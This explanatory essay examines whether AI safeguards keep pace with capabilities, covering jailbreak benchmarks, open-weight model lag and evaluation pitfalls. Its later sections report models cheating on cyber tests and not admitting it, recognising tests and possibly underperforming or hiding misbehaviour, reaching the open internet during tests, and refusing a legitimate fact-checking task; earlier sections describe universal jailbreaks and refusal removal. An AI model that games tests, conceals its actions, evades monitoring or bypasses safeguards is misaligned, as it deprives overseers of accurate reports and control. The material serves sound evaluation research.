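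Safeguards can lag behind capabilities in at least four senses. They might improve more slowly than capabilities, be too weak from the start, arrive after the capability they are supposed to contain, or exist at some developers but not others. These problems can occur separately. A developer that adds excellent safeguards a year late has a problem with timing, not strength, and safeguards could improve steadily at every developer while remaining weak enough for any expert to break.

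The Future of Life Institute's grades, which people cite as evidence on this question, measure companies' conduct rather than their safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the summer 2026 edition, based largely on public documents and a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A company that publishes little will probably score badly under this method even if its product is hard to jailbreak. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. The grades help show whether a company is open about its plans, but determining whether safeguards are falling behind requires test results.

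### Concordia AI's baseline from 2025

For its first quarterly report, covering the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI ran the same tests on models from 15 leading developers. The report is now more than a year old, so it is best read as a starting point.

The Risk Index rises with a model's capability and falls with its safety. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The index has no natural unit, so a 31% rise doesn't mean that an attack became 31% more likely.

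Most of the evidence suggests that growing capability drove these increases. In cyber, top scores rose in a year from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of attack knowledge, from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws, and from 25 to 40 on a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, and they made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. If developers had strengthened safeguards in step with capability, the reasoning models should have had clearly higher Safety Scores.

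Chemistry fits this pattern less well. Scores for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose only slightly and refusal rates barely improved, so the problem was weak safeguards more than a growing gap between safeguards and capabilities.

Concordia AI's tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance gave these results:

| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology questions (SciKnowEval) | 40% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
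| Harmful biology questions (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Harmful chemistry questions (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |

The measured share of models with good safeguards depends heavily on the questions in the biology test. With the same pass mark of 80%, 40% of models pass one of the two tests and 15% pass the other. A claim that "most models" have inadequate safeguards should therefore come with the name of the test.

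These record highs track only the highest index so far, so they don't show how other models' indices changed. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then declined in cyber, biology and chemistry, while those of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. The index of xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control, as did that of Tencent's Hunyuan in biology. The 2025 data therefore support the claim that the riskiest models were getting riskier, but they don't show the same trend at every developer.

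### What changed in 2026

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, announced on 29 May, found that misuse safeguards had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In the 2025 report, by contrast, refusals in chemistry had hardly changed. SecureBio's finding that newer models generally refuse more hazardous biology prompts also suggests that misuse safeguards are improving.

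The stagnation in loss of control was already visible in the 2025 report, where only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early indicator because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or what it intends. Classifiers that block dangerous biology questions don't address dishonesty, which may be why one kind of safety improved without the other. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reached a similar judgement. They credited companies for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), monitoring models' written reasoning and planning for loss of control. But according to Axios, they still judged these measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

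On 12 August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This doesn't contradict the May report, since an index can rise while safeguards improve if capability rises by more. But the platform had changed versions in between, so adding the August rise to the 31% or 38% from 2025 would not give a valid two-year trend.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

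The best evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers pose as attackers and time how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took ten minutes because the testers could exploit a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak, which took experts more than seven hours to find. The institute estimates that the second took about 40 times as long as the first and expects a novice would need far longer.

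It credits extra layers of defence, including new refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of jailbreaks. These safeguards made jailbreaks harder to find, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the testers had them. Across all its tests, the institute found that universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

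There are two reasons not to treat this as a general trend. The first is that the comparison covers only one pair of systems, which the institute doesn't name. If different developers made them, some of the 40-fold difference could be due to the developer rather than the release date. This is plausible because the institute found similar differences among very recent releases. Some fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break.

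Biology is one of the best-defended domains. Outside biology, the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, even in the same model. Some classifiers cover only one kind of request. Developers can also block a topic more freely when it has few legitimate uses, but this is harder in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask the same question.

Seven hours is also not much in absolute terms. At an assumed £150 an hour, the cost of finding a jailbreak rose from £25 to about £1,050. This would deter a curious individual, but probably not a funded group. If the finder published the jailbreak, everyone else could use it for free until the developer fixed it.

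### Comparing scores that have different units

The 40-fold increase in expert time spent on a jailbreak over six months is a little over five doublings, or one every five weeks or so. The time horizon on the institute's cyber tasks was doubling at least every eight months, which is a factor of at least about 1.7 over the same six months. Jailbreak time grew much faster, but this doesn't show that safeguards are outpacing capabilities, because the two figures measure different things and nobody has shown that doubling the expert hours spent on a jailbreak offsets doubling the expert hours needed for a cyber task.

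Percentages cause a subtler problem because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model's score on a hard biology test rises from 50% to 75% while its refusal rate rises from 90% to 97%. The test score rises 25 points and the refusal rate seven, so safeguards seem to lag. Measured in odds, the same results show the test score rising by a factor of 3 (from 1 to 3) and the refusal rate by a factor of about 3.6 (from 9 to about 32), so safeguards seem to be ahead.

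A refusal rate above 90% can't rise much further, but each remaining point matters more. Going from 98% to 99% halves the harmful requests that get through. Capability scores also have a ceiling. When the best model already scores 91.7 on a cyber test, later models can gain at most 8.3 points, so next year's chart will show slower progress even if the models improve faster than before.

One way around this is to measure what an attacker ends up with, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B. The share of dangerous questions answered correctly was *c* × *q*, where *c* is the share the model can answer and *q* is the share of requests that get past its safeguards. In this sense, safeguards keep pace if *c* × *q* does not rise. On Concordia AI's test of exploiting software flaws, the top score rose by a factor of 1.66 (91.7 / 55.4). For a model whose capability grew that much, *q* would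 have to fall by about 40% to keep *c* × *q* constant. Raising the refusal rate from 50% to 70% would be enough, as would raising it from 90% to 94%. The reasoning models in the 2025 report probably did not meet this condition, since their capability was much higher and their safety was roughly unchanged.

The formula treats all correct answers as equally valuable, although an attacker probably gains most from the hard ones that only the newest models can answer. It also fails once someone has a universal jailbreak, because *q* then jumps close to 1. Safeguards have kept up against that attacker only if the cost of finding the jailbreak has grown as fast as the value of the capabilities it unlocks, and no published dataset estimates both in monetary terms.

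The AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. The R² was 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Because this compares models with each other and doesn't track them over time, it doesn't establish that safeguards are lagging. It does count against the hope that safeguards will improve on their own as models get better at recognising tricks. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. It adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language that the classifier monitoring it doesn't.

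### Whether safeguards are too weak

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more measured than some of its coverage. Bengio and colleagues judge that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more than 100 experts worked on the report, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries. The report is a careful summary of other people's research and adds no new measurements.

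Much of the evidence appeared in a November 2025 interim update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Models had become more resistant to attack during the year, but skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time (1 − 0.5^0.1). *Second key update*, a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes safeguards as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks.

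Safeguards can be improving and still be too weak, and the two claims need different evidence. The strongest evidence that they are too weak is that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to late 2025, so none met the standard of stopping a skilled attacker. The leading companies' safeguards do much better by the standard of stopping ordinary users, and the institute's figures suggest that getting past the best biology safeguards now takes real skill.

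The standard for safeguards also rises as models improve. *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a forum post, describes a shift in how companies argue that their models are safe. Once a developer can no longer rule out that its model would help with a weapon, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards working. Safeguards that were good enough for last year's model can therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if they work as well as before.

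According to the post, safeguards against misuse through a company's own service will probably improve somewhat, but theft of the model weights is a greater concern. Someone who steals the weights can bypass every classifier, and the results of the tests described so far would stay the same.

### Whether safeguards arrive late

The developers that added precautionary safeguards in 2025 did so at release. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

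Whether the stronger safeguards released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were late depends on which capability they were for. Models had overtaken experts on the AI Security Institute's biology and troubleshooting questions by mid-2024. By that measure, the safeguards arrived about a year after the capability, and during that year people could use models that outscored experts but had weaker safeguards.

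But if the capability that matters is helping a novice complete laboratory work, the null result of the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that safeguards may well have been in place before models could do this, though the trial was too small to settle the question. Still, given the evidence available to them, the developers who acted in 2025 don't look obviously late.

Cyber is a clearer case of late safeguards. By the end of 2025, criminals were using AI in their operations, yet the AI Security Institute was still finding jailbreaks much more easily outside biology than within it. Developers had focused their best defences on biology, where the worst case was most severe, while the documented misuse was happening in other areas. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic introduced a protection before general access by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first.

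The AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to contain a capability forever. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some of them won't safeguard it. Strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability and attackers can't yet use it cheaply. On this view, a safeguard that somebody eventually breaks may still have been worth having if defenders used the time.

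### A widening spread and what it does to an average

The most consistent finding is that safeguards differ between developers. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on jailbreak resistance throughout Concordia AI's 2025 tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that safety varied significantly among frontier models and that Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest on its index. In 2026, the jailbreak tests by Gray Swan and FAR.AI still found large differences between developers.

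The falling indices at DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax in 2025 suggest that some developers with weaker safeguards were catching up. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and steps by the makers of Kimi to curb cyber offence. No tracker has run the same safeguard tests on the same developers for long enough to show whether the spread is still widening.

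If it is widening, an average will hide it. Suppose five developers have these refusal rates for dangerous requests:

| Invented developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 98% |
| B | 55% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 55% |
| D | 45% | 40% |
| E | 40% | 27% |
| Average | 50% | 62% |

The average refusal rate rises by 12 points, so safeguards are improving by this measure. But they have got worse against someone who looks for the most permissive model. Model E refused 40% of this person's requests in the first year and 27% in the second.

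The average can also move when no developer changes anything. If a sixth company enters the market with a refusal rate of 14%, the year 2 average drops from 62% to 54%. Concordia AI reports that on SOSBench-Bio, 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful prompts, 35% refused fewer than 20%, and the rest were somewhere in between. Those shares fit any average from about 22% to 62%, so the average could change a lot without any model crossing the 20% or 80% threshold.

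Weighting by use gives a different year 2 average, about 83% if A and B each have 40% of all users and the other three share the remainder equally. That is the better figure for people who put a dangerous question to whatever chatbot they already have, which probably covers most casual misuse. A determined attacker faces E's 27%, but how much that matters depends on what E's model can do.

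## How soon the same capabilities reach open-weight models

An open-weight model is usually a determined attacker's most permissive option, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Published estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months, partly because researchers measure it differently.

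### Counting the delay

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on a general index of ability, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no open-weight model had done better, and the delay had grown to 93 days.

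Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every three months and each one matches a closed model that is then two months old. The delay is two months on the day of each release and grows to almost five months just before the next.

In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute measured the delay forwards, from the release of a closed model to the release of the first open model that matched it. This is closer to what a defender wants to know. But the method has to leave out closed models that no open model has matched yet, so recent delays tend to look shorter than they will turn out to be.

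Neither method accounts for unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with them. When a release is restricted, as with Mythos Preview, it is also unclear whether to start counting when selected defenders get the model or when the public does.

### Why the estimates differ

The institute's figure of four to eight months combines two results from outside data. The delay was four months on a general index and at most eight on METR's measure of task length. The institute suggests the results may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first explanation. It found a delay of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which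 developers can't train for.

The delay also depends on the capability tested. *Open-weight models*, a page of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the general delay at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the group found a longer delay of six to seven months in cyber. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some scores on the index are based on only a few tests.

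The UK institute has also run its own cyber tests on open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on cyber ranges it did only as well as one released seven months earlier. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges.

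| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | December 2025 | General ability; task length | 4 months; up to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The table's rows cover different tests and models, so the difference between eight months and three does not show that the lag is shrinking. When each measure is compared with its own earlier value, Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate fell.

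A model can be close to the frontier in one subject and far behind in another. In tests by the American institute CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on advanced science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but only 32% on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but NIST reported that it achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20.

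One possible explanation, according to The Decoder, is that some developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive cyber requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of those skills, and a model trained on them could catch up on ordinary benchmarks without learning them. If so, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of capabilities to open ones. This is still a hypothesis, and GLM-5.2 does not fit it well. That model was closer to the frontier in cyber than in general, since CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February 2026.

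There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August version of the model, examines one open-weight model in more depth. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, and Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. These are good terms for a paid evaluation, though DeepSeek still made the decision to commission it.

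The tests covered cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests with and without external guardrails, which are safeguards outside the model.

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help less knowledgeable people with troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but was not the strongest model tested. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided persuading people on harmful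 topics more often than its predecessor did, but clearly less often than the other models. It had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods.

The model was much safer than its predecessor when it wasn't under attack. Under jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If Concordia AI measured the falls without guardrails and on the same scale, the model with guardrails still scored at least about 20 points lower under attack than without one in the domain with the smallest gain.

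With guardrails on, the model did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models. But Concordia AI tested it only by sending requests and reading its answers. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model, so the measured drops probably understate what a skilled attacker could do with a downloaded copy. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

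An attacker free to choose would probably prefer GLM-5.3 because it is more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude needs outside confirmation. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its cyber tasks, which gives some outside support to the claim that open-weight models have weak safeguards.

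### Why guardrails don't travel with the weights

The guardrails on a company's own service are programs separate from the model, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the chance to improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, or to withdraw the model. DeepSeek's August version may be much safer than the one from April, but anyone who kept the April weights can keep using and sharing them. By contrast, when SecureBio found that trained refusals had failed in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could repair the model before anyone outside the company had a copy.

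A developer's last chance to act is therefore before it publishes the weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Anthropic's results suggest that the model was still easy to misuse after this work, but the delay gave defenders a little more time.

### Safeguards that might survive a download

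Because people can often remove trained refusals easily, researchers have also tested how hard it is to undo the effects of filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without the text they had filtered out about dual-use biology, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

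This is the most encouraging result for open release, but it has two large limitations. The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering works on frontier models, which may be able to work out facts they never read.

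Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for cyber. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous topics and keep most of biology. If cyber skill comes largely from programming skill, as AISI believes, there is no comparably small set of texts to remove. AISI judges that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### The case for open release

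Open weights give researchers direct access to a model's parameters, which closed services do not. Some safety research requires this access, including work by AISI's own staff. A hospital or ministry can also run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw their copy.

Price is another argument for open-weight models. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Interconnects AI says that users save a great deal once an open model can do a given task, while closed models keep their customers by making more valuable tasks possible. Small organisations that cannot afford a specialist can use open-weight models to check their own systems, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. But attackers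 pay the same low prices. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, has also argued that people exaggerate the danger. A month after the release of GLM-5.3, which had reached the level of Mythos Preview, he saw little public evidence of harm. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, with more attacks but no step change. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stands by this but admits he is nervous and doubts that "fine" is the right word.

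Lambert is right that a working exploit is only one stage of an attack, but his argument is weakest where it reasons from September back to April. Anthropic's partners had used the months in between to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If little harm followed the release of GLM-5.3, that head start may be part of the reason, and a leak in April would have removed it. Lambert also wrote before the NCSC warned in November about AI-assisted attacks, which often relied on open-weight models.

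### What governments can do with the time

AISI describes the delay as time to prepare. An institute that tests a closed model learns roughly what capabilities anyone will be able to download some months later. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, a delay of four to seven months would put a comparable open-weight model between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This range is useful for planning but isn't a forecast, because AISI warns that past delays don't show whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in capability.

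Before open-weight models catch up, a government can give the operators of power grids and hospitals access to the closed model, get them to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds, and replace systems that nobody can fix. It can also press software makers to ship fixes faster. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Proposed restrictions on irreversible releases would lengthen this delay, but Uren (2026) argues that open-weight progress has already made it impossible to confine these cyber capabilities to well-meaning users.

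The risk can grow even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. Cyber time horizons are doubling every 4.7 months, so models that trail by four to seven months can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the leading models can. That ratio stays the same as the tasks get longer, so people have the same number of months to prepare for a more capable model each time.

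Seven months may be enough to patch important software, but it is a short time to prepare for biological threats, which can mean building laboratories, stockpiling protective equipment or developing a vaccine. Governments can start preparing earlier if they test closed models before release.

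## What can make the measurements misleading

Testing closed models early helps governments prepare only if the results are roughly right. Some errors make a model look less dangerous than it is, others make it look more dangerous, and a few can do either. Errors that understate the danger are harder to rule out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, it shows that it can do at least that much. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have brought it out.

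### Errors that make a model look too weak

The most familiar cause of misleading measurements is weak elicitation, which can come from poor tools, poor prompts, or a cap on how many tokens a model may use on each task. AISI found that raising such caps changes measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

The testing budget can change how fast models appear to improve, which complicates tracking many of them. Suppose an old model scores 30% with a small budget and 32% with a large one, while a new model scores 40% and 70%. A tester using the small budget would report a gain of 10 points, and one using the large budget would report 38. Evaluators can check for this by raising the budget until scores level off, but that gets expensive when scores keep rising.

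Counting refusals as wrong answers also makes a model look weaker than it is, as in the Heron example. Testers who can't get a version of the model that doesn't refuse sometimes leave the refused questions out, as SecureBio did when it reported GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score. This can mislead because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the others right, it scores 36% with refusals counted as errors and 60% with them left out. Its true ability could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on how many of the 40 refused questions it could have answered correctly.

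Refusals also hinder people who study the tests. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking a team of AI agents to fact-check his review of the field. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he went back to checking it by hand.

Once models reach the highest achievable score on a benchmark, it can't measure further progress, so a new model can look no more dangerous than the last one. That score may be below 100%. If 5% of the questions have a wrong answer in the answer key, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and one that scores 99% probably had access to the answer key. Evaluators can look for errors in the key by having experts recheck the questions that every strong model gets "wrong". The longer-term remedy is to write harder tasks, as AISI did with its cyber ranges.

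### Errors that make a model look too strong

Test questions often end up on the internet and then in training data. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, which makes it look more capable than it is. Evaluators guard against this by keeping questions private or using unpublished results, as OpenAI did for Bio-Probe. They can also compare scores on public and private tests. The delay of open-weight models is longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Leaked questions could explain this, but so could tuning models for well-known tests.

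In safeguard tests, by contrast, the error makes a model look safer than it is. A developer that trains its model on the exact prompts in a refusal test will get a high refusal rate.

Cheating has become a larger problem than leaks for tests of agents. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for answers or attacked systems that weren't part of the exercise. Getting the answer this way shows a different skill from the one the test was supposed to measure.

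Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model.

AISI uses a language model to check the full record of each run for cheating, and its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is much less reliable. Models often didn't admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating its staff can recognise, but it doesn't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

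#### How cheating spoiled one measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
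|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual method counts cheating attempts as failures. This may give too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting these attempts as successes almost certainly gives too high a figure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

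METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but an outside evaluation is supposed to reduce dependence on the developer's own numbers. A trend is also weak evidence of whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it.

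OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Small samples

Chance can raise or lower a score. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, a rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If AISI ran the other models about as many times, the gap between GPT-5.4 (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

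More runs reduce this error, but running every model equally often on every task wastes money on tasks whose results are already clear. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where a result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Small samples are a bigger problem when the behaviour being tested for is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, a test of 20 runs will miss it about 82% of the time. A clean result from 20 runs is therefore weak evidence about a model that customers will run millions of times.

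### Models that recognise tests

Repeating a test doesn't make the result more accurate if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Joe O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Such a model might deliberately underperform in a capability test, or act more safely and cooperatively than it would in real use. Either behaviour would make the risk look lower than it is.

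Models can come to reason more about being tested even when developers don't train them to. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities. It says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such awareness could undermine the safety assessments that European and Californian law requires.

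Published rates of evaluation awareness are hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. That score alone doesn't show how much the model's answers changed. Forkast reports that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

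The drop from 43% to 16% may not be an improvement, because the figures cover only what the model put into words. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed as many and mentioned fewer of them. METR, which could read the model's unedited reasoning, saw substantial awareness of its situation.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it and shared the incidents. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sensible, but it means that no result is plainly good news for a developer. A fall in misbehaviour is easier to trust if the developer has not trained the model against its own written reasoning, since such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions.

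Evaluation awareness can also make the risk look too high. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cyber tests after being told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An evaluation partner had set up the tests wrongly. The systems Claude reached were real, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do if it knew that.

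Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, or repeat a test with the signs of testing removed, but both are difficult. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in an AISI sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software safely) identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Observing models in real use avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. But this method finds problems only after people have started using a model, so it is a poor way to discover whether the model can help with a weapon.

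### What a score leaves out

Even an accurate score is only one part of an estimate of risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, drew on hundreds of papers for a 2026 review. It mainly discusses how far biosecurity benchmarks are from measuring real-world risk and what work remains to connect the two.

A high score on troubleshooting questions, for example, doesn't show whether someone could obtain the necessary materials and equipment, or how many people, if any, want to misuse the model. It also doesn't measure practical skill, which Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory trial to test.

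Two models with identical scores can carry different risks because misuse of one may be easier to detect. Suppliers, colleagues and the police may notice a dangerous project, and so may the AI company if the person behind it uses the company's service. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with a developer.

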